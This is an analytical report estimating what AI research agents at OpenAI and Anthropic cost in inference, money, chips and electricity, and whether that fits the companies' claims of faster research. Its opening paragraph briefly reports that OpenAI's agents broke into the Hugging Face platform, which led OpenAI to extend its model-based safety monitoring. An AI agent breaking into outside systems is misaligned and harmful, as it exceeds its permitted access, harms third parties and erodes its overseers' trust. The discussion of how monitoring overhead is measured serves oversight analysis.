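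OpenAI uses other models to monitor its agents for unsafe behaviour. Mink, who writes for The Rundown AI, says this monitoring takes about 20% as much inference as the activity it covers, though the share varies by workload. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended monitoring to more of its systems, which probably increased the total inference used for monitoring.

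Monitoring adds to the compute bill without adding research labour. If OpenAI monitors all its researchers' agents and leaves that cost out of their daily totals, the minimum October mean rises from $3,260 to about $3,900, and the annual bill for 1,000 researchers rises from $815 million to $980 million. Anyone who estimated research labour from the number of chips in use would overestimate it by counting the monitors as researchers.

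#### Signs of useful work

Some of OpenAI's evidence suggests that agents are saving people time. 凤凰网 reports that daily posts in an internal channel where researchers asked other teams for technical help have fallen by more than half since January. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. These changes would be hard to explain if the agents were idle or wasteful, because researchers would have kept asking for help with problems the agents hadn't solved.

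OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens into six phases of AI development, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output.

According to The Rundown AI's summary, researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Such an insight could be worth more than thousands of hours of monitoring, yet might take very few tokens.

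### Whether the usage fits the claims

OpenAI says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it does not quantify the overall gain and expects it to be smaller than the growth in usage. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to calculate how much acceleration the October running time could support. The calculation assumes a labour exponent of 0.55 and a parallel penalty of 0.7, holds experiment compute fixed, and adds the agents' contribution to the researchers' own full-time work.

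| Human work replaced by an agent-hour | Basis | Resulting pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | OpenAI's survey on trading staff for agents | 1.2 times |
| 28 minutes | Agents work at human speed and succeed 46% of the time | 1.6 times |
| 1 hour | An agent is as productive as a researcher | 2.1 times |
| 6.2 hours | Needed for fourfold progress | 4 times |

The second row ignores the time people spend describing tasks and checking results, which biases it upward. It could still be too low, because agents often finish well-defined tasks much faster than a person would. The exponents are also uncertain. Over Greenblatt's range for the labour exponent, the 2.1 in the third row could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5.

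Any of the first three rows would count as a meaningful acceleration, so OpenAI's usage is consistent with what it says about its overall pace. This is weak support, because much lower usage would also have been consistent with such a modest claim. A claim of fourfold progress would be harder to reconcile with the October figures. Agents would have to replace, on average, more than six hours of a researcher's work for every hour they ran, including hours spent waiting or on failed attempts, unless more experiment compute supplied part of the gain.

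If OpenAI had claimed in late March that its typical researcher produced four times as much with AI, its usage records could have contradicted the claim. The median researcher's $14 a day would have paid for about 37 minutes of agent time at $22.50 an hour, and those 37 minutes would have had to replace 24 hours of human work. The median is the right figure for testing this claim because the claim concerns a typical researcher, not the organisation's total output. By October, the median researcher used enough inference to cover the agent time the same claim would require.

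OpenAI also claims to have built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company clearly runs enough agents to have many such interns. The success rates support the claim less well, since agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, and a few days of work is several times longer. The claim could still be true, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed. But if people have to step in on most day-long tasks, it is hard to count such a system as an extra researcher.

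## Company accounts and cloud contracts

At October's rate, the agents used by every 1,000 OpenAI researchers would cost about $815 million to $2.8 billion a year at API prices. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Even if the agents cost OpenAI the full API price, they would take less than 6% of that total. A claimed speedup would strain the budget only if it were very large or the agents were very unproductive.

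Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus (Form S-1) for its stock-market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors might therefore want to know how much Anthropic spends on agents that do its research, but the published figures don't show this.

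### What the two companies spend

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The table combines quarterly figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, with ratios and growth rates from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The compute figures in the first three rows are calculated by simple arithmetic.

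| Quarter | Revenue (billions) | Compute and infrastructure (billions) | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 | $0.9 | $2.51 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 | $2.0 | $1.48 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 | $3.4 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 | $5.6 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 | $9.9 | $0.58 |

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

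Spending can grow faster than the amount of computing it buys. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on this compute, along with $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Converting the quarter's extra spending into agent-hours at the previous quarter's price would overestimate how many agents it could run.

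OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are less complete. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked audited accounts for 2025, verified by the *Financial Times*, that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The $50 billion for 2026 is a commitment for the whole year, and the rate of spending in October was probably above the year's average. If spending grew steadily, tripling each year, the October rate would be about $65 billion a year.

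### How much goes to research

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $2 billion on inference for customers. The estimate is dated, because OpenAI's total compute spending has since grown about sevenfold and its researchers hardly used agents in 2024. But it still shows that serving customers may take a minority of a developer's compute.

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, or about 60% and 40% of the total. The research figure comes from a report in *The Information* on the cost of training models. Epoch AI assumed that this cost covered all research compute. For the customer figure, Epoch AI used a reported gross margin of 40%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, and assumed that the other 60% of revenue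 paid for inference.

Anthropic's later disclosures imply that it spent roughly $7.4 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in 2025, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion. The similar totals don't confirm the estimated split between research and customers.

However, the cost of inference per dollar of revenue must have fallen after 2025, perhaps by a lot. If it had still been 60 cents in the third quarter of 2026, serving customers would have cost $10.2 billion that quarter, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. The published accounts don't show whether the share of compute used for research also fell.

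### Where research inference appears

Under American accounting rules, a company generally records research spending as an expense when it occurs. The cost of running an agent that rewrites training scripts would normally count as research and development, along with researchers' salaries and the cost of the experiments the agent launches. An outsider who saw only the total couldn't tell whether the money had paid for more agents, more people or a larger training run.

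Some agent work by the same staff could fall under cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing a product, because the classification depends on the purpose of the work. Suppose an engineer in OpenAI's research organisation asks an agent to repair software that serves ChatGPT. The session would count towards OpenAI's published usage per researcher because of who started it, but OpenAI's accountants might classify the cost as part of running ChatGPT. They might classify the cost as research if the work instead made a future model cheaper to serve.

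A server can process requests from a customer and a researcher's agent in the same batch, but the cloud provider bills for the server, not for each person's tokens. To divide the bill, the developer needs its own records and a rule for allocating idle time. It could reasonably charge each group for the tokens it uses. It could also reasonably charge customers for all the capacity kept ready for busy periods, which would make research inference look cheaper.

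Published accounts can leave out internal transfers. OpenAI could charge its departments API prices for the tokens they use, but it can't earn revenue by selling tokens to itself. Its public accounts would include only its payments to outside suppliers and the costs of any equipment it owns. The $2,400 that OpenAI's median researcher used each day in October therefore measures use, and we shouldn't expect to find that amount in OpenAI's expenses.

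No published line in Anthropic's or OpenAI's accounts reports research inference separately. Anthropic discloses one total for compute and infrastructure. Sacra notes that this total includes spending beyond serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give a gross margin. OpenAI's leaked accounts list cost of revenue separately, and Cape Fear Advisors found that about 81% of that cost went to Microsoft, but this doesn't show which computers ran research agents.

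Changes in how developers obtain chips will also make it harder to compare years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 as notably low, at only $482 million. It was low because suppliers owned most of the equipment, but Anthropic now plans to lease and buy more itself. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Accountants treat some leases similarly, but record part of the cost as interest. Two developers could therefore run identical agents on identical chips and report different operating expenses.

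### Why API prices overstate costs

An API price has to cover more than the compute used for a customer's request. It can include a profit and help pay for staff and the training of new models. A developer's own researchers don't pay that margin on the tokens they use, so their agents cost less than they would at list price.

The available margin estimates are for Anthropic. The 40% margin in 2025 implies a cost of about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter of 2026, or a cost of 56 cents. But Anthropic spent 48 cents per dollar of revenue on compute in that quarter, including compute for research. Unless PitchBook included large costs other than compute, its margin estimate was too low.

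The third-quarter accounts imply that serving a dollar's worth of sales took at most 58 cents of compute on average, which would be the figure if Anthropic had done no research. If only 40% of its compute served customers, as in the 2025 estimate, the cost was about 23 cents. Most of the uncertainty between these figures comes from not knowing how compute was split between research and customers.

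The cost per dollar at list price is probably lower still, because Anthropic doesn't collect the list price for every token. Large customers negotiate discounts, and some users may pay nothing. Subscriptions, which provided 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, give users an allowance for a fixed monthly fee. These all raise the compute used per dollar of revenue without changing the list price. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

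We can't derive a similar limit for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annual revenue at $105 billion in August. Subtracting the $65 billion that Sacra estimates for Anthropic in July leaves about $40 billion for OpenAI, which is less than its compute commitment for 2026. OpenAI may be spending heavily on research and free users, earning low margins from customers, or both.

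#### Batching, caching and spare capacity

Batching makes inference cheaper because a chip can serve several requests at once and share some of the work between them. Agents that don't need immediate replies can wait until there are enough requests to fill a batch. OpenAI charges half price to customers who are willing to wait. If researchers' agents can also wait, their tokens may cost much less than the standard rate used to value them.

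Caching has a similar effect when many agents work on the same codebase, because one agent can reuse the stored results of processing text that another has already sent. The discount on cached input reflects part of this saving, but the discounted rate may not equal the cost of retrieving the stored results.

Additional agent work can be very cheap when it runs on spare capacity. A developer needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and some of them may sit idle at night. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic began metering customers' use between 8 am and 2 pm Eastern time on weekdays. Research agents that run outside those hours could use chips the company has already paid to rent. If those chips would otherwise be idle, the additional cost would be mostly electricity.

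### Why cost can understate the sacrifice

The chips often have other uses. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free compute, according to Tech Brew, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. When chips are scarce, running an agent for a researcher can mean turning away a paying customer, and the value of that lost business is an opportunity cost.

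Suppose an agent uses tokens with a list price of $1,000 that cost the developer $400 to produce. If the developer had already paid for the chips and they would otherwise have been idle, the extra cost is roughly that of the electricity. If a customer would have paid full price for the same tokens, the developer loses $1,000 in revenue. The $400 is the right figure for an accounting budget, but what the company gave up can be much lower or higher.

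OpenAI could lose substantial sales by running its researchers' agents, but it could afford the loss. If the agents of 1,000 researchers used tokens at October's rate for a year, and customers would otherwise have bought every token, OpenAI would lose $815 million to $2.8 billion in sales before any discounts, or 2% to 7% of its estimated annual revenue in August. The loss would be smaller if some of the agents ran when customer demand was low, or if customers would have bought fewer tokens at that price.

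Anthropic could instead serve the customers and buy more chips for its researchers. Its cost would then depend on the price of the additional chips, not the average price of its fleet. Short-term compute made up about half of its compute spending in the third quarter, so extra capacity was probably expensive. A developer with spare chips could run the same number of agents at very little extra cost, which is one reason two companies with equal speedups may report very different compute bills.

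If the agents take chips from experiments instead, the sacrifice appears as slower research rather than lost revenue.

### What share of OpenAI's budget the agents take

The table converts the October bill from list price to cost at 60 cents and 25 cents on the dollar. The 60-cent rate is cautious, since it matches Anthropic's estimated cost in 2025, and the 25-cent rate is close to the 23 cents implied for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. Both conversions assume that OpenAI's costs resemble Anthropic's.

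| | At list price | At 60 cents on the dollar | At 25 cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost per 1,000 researchers | $815 million to $2.8 billion | $490 million to $1.7 billion | $200 million to $700 million |
| Share of $50 billion in compute | 1.6% to 5.6% | 1.0% to 3.4% | 0.4% to 1.4% |

At the more cautious conversion, agents for 1,000 researchers would take about 1% to 3.4% of the year's compute spending. The share is proportional to headcount, so it would be 3% to 10% if OpenAI's research organisation had 3,000 members with the same average use. The October rate also comes from late in a year when compute spending was rising. Comparing it with spending of $65 billion a year would lower every percentage by nearly a quarter.

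These amounts leave plenty of money for serving customers and training models. But if usage kept doubling every month while compute spending tripled every year, the agents used by 1,000 researchers would use up OpenAI's entire compute budget in about six to eight months.

#### Claims large enough to break the budget

OpenAI's October average cost per agent-hour was $71 to $250 at list prices, or $43 to $150 at 60% of list prices. The next table applies that lower cost to a developer with 1,000 researchers and OpenAI's compute budget. It assumes a labour exponent of 0.55, a parallel penalty of 0.7 and fixed experiment compute.

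The last column assumes much lower productivity, with about 8.5 agent-hours needed to replace each human hour, as implied by OpenAI's survey about trading staff for agents.

| Claimed pace of research | Agent-hours if each replaces one human hour | Share of $50 billion | Share if replacing one human hour takes 8.5 agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 million | 1% to 4% | 9% to 31% |
| 4 times | 73 million | 6% to 22% | 53% to 187% |
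| 8 times | 440 million | 38% to 133% | More than 300% |

Doubling research progress would fit the budget in every column. Quadrupling it would be expensive but possible if one agent-hour replaced a full hour of human work. If replacing that hour took 8.5 agent-hours, quadrupling progress would cost at least half of OpenAI's total compute spending, and perhaps nearly twice that total.

A developer couldn't spend its whole budget on agents, because it also has to serve customers, train models and run experiments. If it could spare a quarter of the $50 billion, the largest research speedup it could afford would be somewhere between 4 and 7 times if each agent-hour replaced one human hour, and about 2 to 3 times if replacing a human hour took 8.5 agent-hours.

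Those limits also depend on the labour exponent. With one-for-one replacement, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 moves the quarter-budget limit from as low as 2 times to as high as 11 times. A much larger research staff would lower that limit.

Claims about individual output are much harder to refute from company accounts. At $22.50 an agent-hour, a fourfold gain in output on present tasks for 1,000 researchers would cost $135 million a year. That is about 1% of Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending in the first quarter of 2026, when it surveyed its staff. Even if agents needed ten hours to replace one human hour, the cost would be about 10% of compute spending, so the accounts can't rule out Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain.

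### Cloud contracts

Cloud contracts are much larger than annual spending, so headlines about them can make almost any speedup look affordable. By November, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $895.4 billion for compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion before 2031, with the rest spread over the years to 2045.

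Estimates of the total can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on which agreements a writer includes. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion in the October prospectus. Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion, while Parekh arrived at about $800 billion. All three were writing about the same filing, days before Anthropic published the larger total.

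Checking a claimed speedup against a cloud contract requires knowing the payments for the period of the claim. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. That averages about $10 billion a year, but the average is only a rough guide because the capacity may arrive gradually. Using the full $100 billion to judge a speedup claimed in 2026 would overstate the compute available from this contract at least tenfold.

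#### Capacity that may never arrive

Some commitments depend on events outside the developer's control. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments is conditional or open to termination. Suppliers may still need financing, buildings or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of the agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease for its facility. Anthropic warned investors that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

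Very little of that conditional capacity matters for present speedup claims. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. An outsider who counted all of the capacity as available to today's agents would include chips that may not be installed yet.

Even a contract already in operation can end early. Forlini reports that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. At full delivery, the payments come to about $3.1 billion a month, close to Anthropic's entire monthly compute spending in the third quarter. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so the payments can reach $120.5 billion only if neither cancels.

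OpenAI's capacity also arrives with a delay. The company mostly rents chips through long-term cloud contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between when Nvidia sells a chip and when OpenAI can use it. A contract signed in the month of a speedup claim is therefore poor evidence about the chips used to produce the speedup.

Financing is less likely to prevent delivery across the whole industry. Epoch AI reported in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that the largest developers plan projects that cost far more than their current profits, but concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Individual suppliers can still fail to raise money, and the published total doesn't show which of them will deliver on time.

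#### A ceiling on a contract, not on a company

A contract for "up to" a certain capacity limits what a developer can use under that agreement, but not its total compute, because the developer can sign more contracts or buy compute at short notice. If Anthropic's compute spending continued to grow fourfold a year, it would spend roughly $100 billion in the year to September 2027, well above the $69.8 billion in payments it had already agreed to make. Payments and accounting expenses don't always fall in the same period, but the difference is too large to treat signed contracts as a firm upper limit.

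A minimum payment also doesn't guarantee that the developer will use the chips. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the agreements he counted, by value, and has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If customer demand fell short of its forecasts, Anthropic could have a lot of paid-for compute available for research agents at little extra cost. If demand exceeded the forecasts, customers might need the same chips, and the researchers' share could shrink with no change in the contract.

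Contracts rarely specify the share of compute used for research inference. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon provides capacity to train and run Claude, which could include customer requests, research agents and experiments. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* describes an older OpenAI projection of about $235 billion through 2028, which also combines training models with running them. A developer could greatly increase its research inference, or stop it entirely, without changing the terms of such a contract or the total in such a projection.

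## Chips and electricity

Doubling research progress at a developer with 1,000 researchers would take 12 million agent-hours a year, which would cost between about $460 million and $1.8 billion at OpenAI's August prices. This work needs little hardware. It is equivalent to about 1,400 agents running around the clock for a year, which a few hundred to 1,400 current chips could run on less than 3 megawatts (MW). The largest AI data centres can draw hundreds of times as much power.

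The example is close to real usage. At October's average of 45.6 agent-hours per researcher per workday, 1,000 OpenAI researchers would use 11.4 million agent-hours a year.

### From agents to megawatts

The physical estimate takes two steps:

chips = agents running at once × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip

megawatts = chips × megawatts per chip × site overhead

Site overhead is the factor that adds the power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

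We can estimate a chip's output from Epoch AI's model of global inference capacity, which covers about 3.5 million Blackwell chips (GB200s and GB300s) installed in racks of 72. In that model, every chip runs Kimi K2.6, an open AI model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers). Dividing the total output by the number of chips gives the output per chip, and dividing that by 35 tokens a second per agent gives the number of agents each chip can serve.

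NVIDIA reports that a GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, or 61,400 agents per megawatt, which implies 0.94 kilowatts per chip. This power covers only the chip and its memory, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which announced the benchmark. For a whole system, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test fleet of over 1,000 chips of many types that runs on about 2 megawatts. The table therefore uses 2 kilowatts per chip, which implies that a site draws slightly more than twice the power of its chips and their memory.

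| Input tokens per 1,000 of output | Output tokens per second per chip | Agents per chip | Chips for 1,400 agents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,800 | 165 | 9 | 0.02 MW |
| 25,000 | 1,700 | 50 | 28 | 0.06 MW |
| 128,000 | 145 | 4 | 340 | 0.7 MW |

Even with the longest inputs, all 1,400 agents fit in five racks. The middle row can be checked against the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, whose requests have a similar average input of about 27,000 tokens. The benchmark's result was 57.5 agents per chip, each receiving about 30 tokens a second, which is close to the 50 calculated from Epoch AI's model. The agreement is partly luck, because the benchmark used a different open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and allowed caching.

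### Why long contexts take so many chips

A chip that generates text spends most of its time moving data, not calculating. To generate one token for each agent, a rack running Kimi K2.6 reads the entire model from memory, about 500 gigabytes. One read serves all the agents on the rack, so the rack reads less model data per agent when it serves more of them. But it must also read a cache of each agent's conversation so far, and agents with different conversations can't share that read.

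A cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and over 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000. With conversations that long, reading the caches of about 120 agents takes as long as reading the whole model. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison, because the chips calculate only one new token per agent at a time. Epoch AI calibrated its model of inference against 111 real test runs and found that chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, the speed at which they read data.

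Memory size also limits how many conversations a chip can hold at once, however fast its arithmetic. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, which leaves room for about 3,000 long conversations once the model is loaded, or roughly 40 per chip.

Epoch AI's figure of four agents per chip is far below that limit because it leaves out caching. Without caching, the chip must process all 128,000 input tokens again for every request. The chip's arithmetic speed limits this processing, and the work grows faster than the length of the input. Four agents per chip is therefore an underestimate for a well-run system.

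Quilici and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured what happens when memory fills up by replaying recorded coding sessions on eight-chip servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 384 agents on eight B300 chips, or 48 per chip, 91% of the input was already in the chips' own fast memory. With 196 agents on eight B200 chips, only 73% was, and most of the rest came from the server's slower memory. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but it had room for about twice as much stored conversation because the model takes up the same space on both.

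The right context length for research agents is uncertain. AA-AgentPerf's average of 27,000 tokens comes from agents fixing problems in public code, with sessions cut off at about 131,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports a median of 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request in real Claude Code sessions. Agents that work on a research problem for hours probably have context lengths closer to those in the Claude Code sessions, which makes the last row of the table the most relevant.

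### The same agents on a frontier model

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic use larger models than Kimi K2.6. Quilici and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on a single server of eight B200 chips.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) provides a way to adjust for this. It estimates how many hours agents could work on all the AI chips that memory suppliers can support from 2025 through 2027. The agents could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees if they ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only as many as 140 million to 700 million if they ran on today's most capable models. A top model therefore needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If that ratio applies to AA-AgentPerf's result, a GB300 chip can run between one and five agents on a top model.

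At that rate, 1,400 agents need between 280 and 1,400 chips and draw 0.6 to 2.8 MW. For comparison, the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, which Amazon operates for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and as much computing power as 700,000 H100 chips. The agents needed to double the research progress of 1,000 people would use at most about 0.25% of that power capacity.

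### Why the dollar estimate is so much higher

New Carlisle cost about $35 billion to build, or $32 million per megawatt. With that cost spread over five years and electricity at an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, the hardware and electricity for 1,400 agents on a top model cost roughly $4 million to $19 million a year. Those agents would run for a total of about 12 million hours a year, which would cost $84 million to $300 million at the token prices from the experiments by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues.

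Much of the gap comes from how developers charge for input. An agent that makes requests like those in SemiAnalysis' recordings, writes 35 tokens a second and waits one second for each tool call can make about 260 requests an hour. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, an hour of this work costs about $24 if 96% of the input is cached. About $19 of that pays for 37 million input tokens, and reusing the cached ones may cost the developer much less than it charges.

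List prices also include a margin. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells close to cost and that OpenAI keeps half of the price. If so, OpenAI spends about 3.75 times as much per token to run GPT-5.5 as Moonshot spends to run Kimi. An outsider who attributed the whole price difference to model size would then overestimate the number of chips needed by a factor of two.

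Assuming that every chip is fully loaded day and night makes the hardware estimate too low. If researchers ran all their agents only during a 2,000-hour working year, 6,000 agents would be running at once, and the developer would need more than four times as many chips, though it could use them for other work at night.

OpenAI's $71 to $250 per agent-hour in October is three to ten times the $24 that an agent at ordinary speed would cost. Two possible reasons for the difference are faster output and larger models, which both require more chips. If extra computing explained the entire difference, 1,400 agents could need as much as 29 MW.

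The hardware estimate also leaves out experiments, which can use far more electricity than the agents that run them. In METR's NanoGPT test, each agent could use 32 H100 chips. Giving 1,400 agents the same number would take 44,800 chips and about 45 MW, assuming one kilowatt per H100, including site overhead. A developer could therefore use much less power by running fewer experiments, without reducing the number of agents.

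### Agent capacity grows faster than computing power

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip serves models, and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing power, measured by arithmetic speed, grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. In May, Epoch AI had projected growth of 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length.

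Part of the difference comes from newer chips, which have more and faster memory and work together in larger groups. On AA-AgentPerf, a GB300 chip served 41 times as many agents as an H200, the previous generation, and 24 times as many per megawatt. The next generation, Vera Rubin, may repeat much of that gain. On SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions, NVIDIA measured Vera Rubin's output per megawatt at up to 30 times the GB300's, at 160 tokens a second.

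Software changes can also raise capacity without new chips. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that increased output by 141% on the same workload, although agents waited longer for the first token of each reply. A fix to another program raised the share of input it could reuse from 5.6% to 96%.

These gains quickly make a compute check out of date. Suppose an outsider takes the number of agents a developer could run last year and scales it up by the growth in the developer's computing power. If the developer's hardware improved at the global rate, the estimate would be too low by nearly half. If the developer had been close to its limit, this error would make a true claim look impossible.

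### A forecast from 2025

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) used the physical method to predict how many research agents a leading AI company could run in 2027. The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Dean considered the estimates of chip production fairly well informed but called the estimate of how a company would divide its compute "a best guess".

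The calculation starts with the world's stock of AI chips, which Dean expected to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The leading company would use 15% to 20% of them, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Dean estimated that the share of this compute running research agents would rise from 1% in 2024 to 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. It would stop there because more agents would have too few chips for their experiments. Experiments would take 6% of the company's compute in 2026 and 35% by the end of 2027.

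Dean used memory and bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, to estimate how many agents that share could run. In the forecast, a specialised chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory runs a model of 10 trillion parameters. With the model loaded and some space reserved, each chip can hold 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens, and each agent gets 45 tokens a second. The company could instead spread the model over ten chips and serve only ten agents, each at 1,350 tokens a second. Each agent would then be 30 times as fast, but the same chips would serve 440 times fewer agents. Dean chose a point in between, with 300,000 agents each writing 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 each writing 430 a second by the end of the year.

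The forecast growth rates have held up well. Dean's figures for annual chip production rise 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold a year, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025 and increased its computing power about fourfold a year, somewhat faster than Dean's 3.4-fold. Dean expected the leading company to spend $30 billion to $40 billion on compute in 2026, but OpenAI committed to about $50 billion.

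The number of agents is much further from the forecast. At October's rate, every 1,000 OpenAI researchers keep an average of about 1,300 agents running around the clock. Even 3,000 researchers would run only about 3,900 agents, or one seventy-fifth of the 300,000 that Dean forecast for a few months later. Agent-hours per researcher grew 1.8-fold between mid-August and October. If that pace continued, 3,000 researchers would be running 300,000 agents around the end of 2027.

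Dean's 4% for 2026 looks about right in dollars, however. If OpenAI's real cost is 60 cents per dollar of list price, agents used by 1,000 of its researchers would take 1% to 3.4% of its compute spending. Yet measured in chips, those agents would use less than 0.1% of the computing power that Dean expected the leading company to have. The two shares differ so much that either OpenAI's real cost is far below 60 cents per dollar of list price or its agents use many more chips per hour than the benchmarks suggest.

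Dean also underestimated how much inference would go to monitoring. The forecast assumes that a model that uses less compute checks half of all text, which adds 5% to the inference it covers. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20%.

### What a site's energy can rule out

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track their construction, power and computing capacity. These records are good evidence about timing, because a building that had no roof in March can't have contributed to a speedup claimed that month. They also give an upper limit on the number of agents a site could run, but only if we know which chips it uses, which satellite images don't show. A megawatt of GB300 chips serves 24 times as many agents as a megawatt of H200s.

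The table shows how much power several claims about research pace would require. It assumes that each chip runs one to five top-model agents and that the developer has 1,000 researchers and fixed experiment compute. The last column uses the much lower productivity implied by OpenAI's survey about trading staff for agents.

| Claimed pace of research | Agents running around the clock | Power if an agent-hour replaces one human hour | Power if replacing it takes 8.5 agent-hours |
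|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,400 | 0.6 to 2.8 MW | 5 to 24 MW |
| 4 times | 8,300 | 3 to 17 MW | 28 to 142 MW |
| 8 times | 50,000 | 20 to 100 MW | 170 to 850 MW |

A company with a gigawatt of power could run any of these workforces, although the largest would leave little for customers or training. Electricity supply is a stronger test of a small developer's claim. If the developer's only site had a 10 MW grid connection and no generators, it couldn't run 50,000 agents on a top model with current chips. It could still run them on a small open model, so the outsider would also need to know which model the agents used.

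Claims of much larger workforces are easier to rule out. Dean's 300,000 agents, running at 230 tokens a second each, would need roughly 0.8 to 4 GW with current chips and top models. A developer claiming such a workforce today would need at least most of a site the size of New Carlisle. If satellite images and permits showed that it had access to only 200 MW, the claim would be false unless its models produced several times as many tokens per unit of energy as the benchmarks suggest.

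A grid connection limits how much power a site can draw from the grid, but the site may use less or generate additional power itself. A bill or meter reading gives the energy the site bought, so a low reading can show that a finished building is half empty. Neither figure shows how much of the power went to agents rather than to other work on the same chips. A developer can also spread its agents over several rented sites, where the bills include other companies' computing.

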